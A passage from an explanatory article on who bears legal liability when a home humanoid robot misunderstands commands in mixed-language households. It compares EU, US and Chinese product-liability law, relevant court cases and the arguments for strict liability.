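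The amended AI Act defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people, which fits a robot's safety filter. Under strict conditions, it also lets makers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. A maker could therefore check whether its filter fails more often for one ethnic group, but that provision does not require it to.

In the EU, machinery makers must provide instructions in a language that users can easily understand, but each country decides which language that is. Ireland could accept English even if a grandmother in the household reads only Spanish. An English manual may therefore satisfy the language rule, but that doesn't prove the robot is safe.

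Companies also use voluntary standards to show that their products are safe. Makers who follow ISO 13482, the 2014 international standard for personal care robots, are expected to consider wrong decisions by the robot and people with different levels of knowledge and physical ability. A lost "No" could count as a wrong decision, and a visitor who speaks another language is a foreseeable bystander. But the standard sets no maximum error rate for spoken commands in any language, so a robot could meet it and still handle mixed speech badly. A planned revision widens the standard to service robots in general. Sárosi's review of humanoid safety research found that work on standards lags behind the technology.

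### What would happen in the United States?

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. An injured bystander can usually sue the robot's maker, and would probably claim a design defect, a failure to warn, or both.

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A neighbour scalded by a robot would therefore look for a practical change that could have prevented the injury, such as having the robot read its plan back before moving hot liquids. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Mixing two languages at home is not really misuse, and makers generally have to plan even for misuse if it is foreseeable.

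American courts have considered which languages a written warning needs. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who could not read English gave her baby aspirin, and the child became severely ill. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to print warnings in Spanish, partly because regulators required only English. The court left open whether misleading advertising in another language could make a manufacturer liable.

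Two federal cases from Florida suggest that a company's advertising can affect whether an English warning is enough. In *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr* (1992), the sellers of a flammable oil had advertised in Miami's Spanish-language media, and the court let a jury decide whether their English warning was adequate. In *Farias v. Mr. Heater* (2012), the buyer of a gas heater had no evidence of marketing aimed at Spanish speakers, and she lost. A maker that advertises its robot in Spanish therefore takes on more legal risk than one that does not. But these cases concerned labels that customers couldn't read, and a court might treat a robot that misunderstands a spoken command differently.

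Discrimination law probably adds little. US federal law forbids discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which could cover a publicly funded care agency that supplies robots but usually not a company selling them to families. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue under that law over rules that disadvantage a group unintentionally. A California statute forbids businesses to discriminate by primary language but does not require them to offer services in languages other than English. Courts have not yet settled whether such laws apply to a robot that accepts Spanish but protects Spanish speakers less well.

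The neighbour might also recover less than in Europe. Suppose a jury values the injury at $100,000 and finds the maker 70% responsible and the father 30%. In some US states the maker would owe only $70,000, and the neighbour would have to seek the rest from the father. Under the EU Directive, the maker of a defective robot would owe the neighbour the full amount.

When he bought the robot, the father may also have agreed to an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The neighbour never agreed to anything, and American courts do not usually bind outsiders to such a clause. It may be less clear whether the clause binds family members who use the robot every day, particularly if they have accepted the terms in an app.

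### China

China is likely to face these questions early. In July, China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported that UBTech had received more than 13,361 advance orders for a line of humanoids, over ten times its full-size humanoid sales in 2025. UBTech aims two of the models at households and individuals.

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products, and an injured person can claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. Chinese law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger, or as a failure to meet a mandatory safety standard if one exists. A standard that tested robots only on Mandarin speech would therefore give little help to a family that speaks Cantonese or Shanghainese at home.

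The recent Chinese proposals are not binding law. An initiative on companion robots from two industry bodies focuses on ethical limits. The People's Daily Overseas Edition commentary that called for settling responsibility in advance also mentions older people's unclear speech as a difficulty for home robots. It suggests technical standards and insurance for leased robots, partly to lower the cost of mistakes while the technology improves.

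### Should the maker always pay?

The main argument for strict liability is that the maker has the most control over the risk. It chooses the speech recogniser, sets the filter's threshold and decides which actions need confirmation. It can also measure error rates by language, which a family can't do without dangerous tests at home.

A maker can also spread the cost of injuries across all its robots. At a hypothetical rate of one $20,000 injury per 1,000 robots each year, compensation would cost $20 a robot, or about a third of 1% of NEO's $5,988 annual subscription. Without compensation, an injured neighbour would bear the whole $20,000. A small charge on every robot may therefore be fairer than a ruinous bill for one person.

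Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that owners' choices also contribute to accidents. An owner may ignore updates, choose the wrong language or let the robot carry boiling water through a room full of children. If the maker always pays, owners have less reason to be careful around visitors. This argument is strongest when the owner had clear information and a practical way to avoid the accident, and weak when the maker advertised Spanish support without warning that adding an English noun could make the robot miss a "no".

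Both sides can agree that the neighbour should be compensated quickly but disagree about who should ultimately pay. A law could require the maker to pay first, then let it recover part of the money from a seriously careless owner. The EU Directive allows national rules of this kind. An owner who had followed the instructions would have little to fear, but the threat of a claim could still worry families who can't read the instructions.

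A more difficult objection is that strict liability could lead makers to drop smaller languages. A company might decide that its few sales to Yoruba-speaking families do not justify the legal risk. The rule on foreseeable use partly counters this, because families would still speak Yoruba at home if the company stopped advertising support for it, and the company could still be liable. Makers would therefore have more reason to build robots that permit only low-risk actions when they detect uncertainty about a command.

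Even strict liability can't help the neighbour if the maker has gone bankrupt, which is a real possibility in a young industry. The Directive does not require makers to carry insurance. It allows but does not require countries to set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people who can't recover money from an insolvent company.
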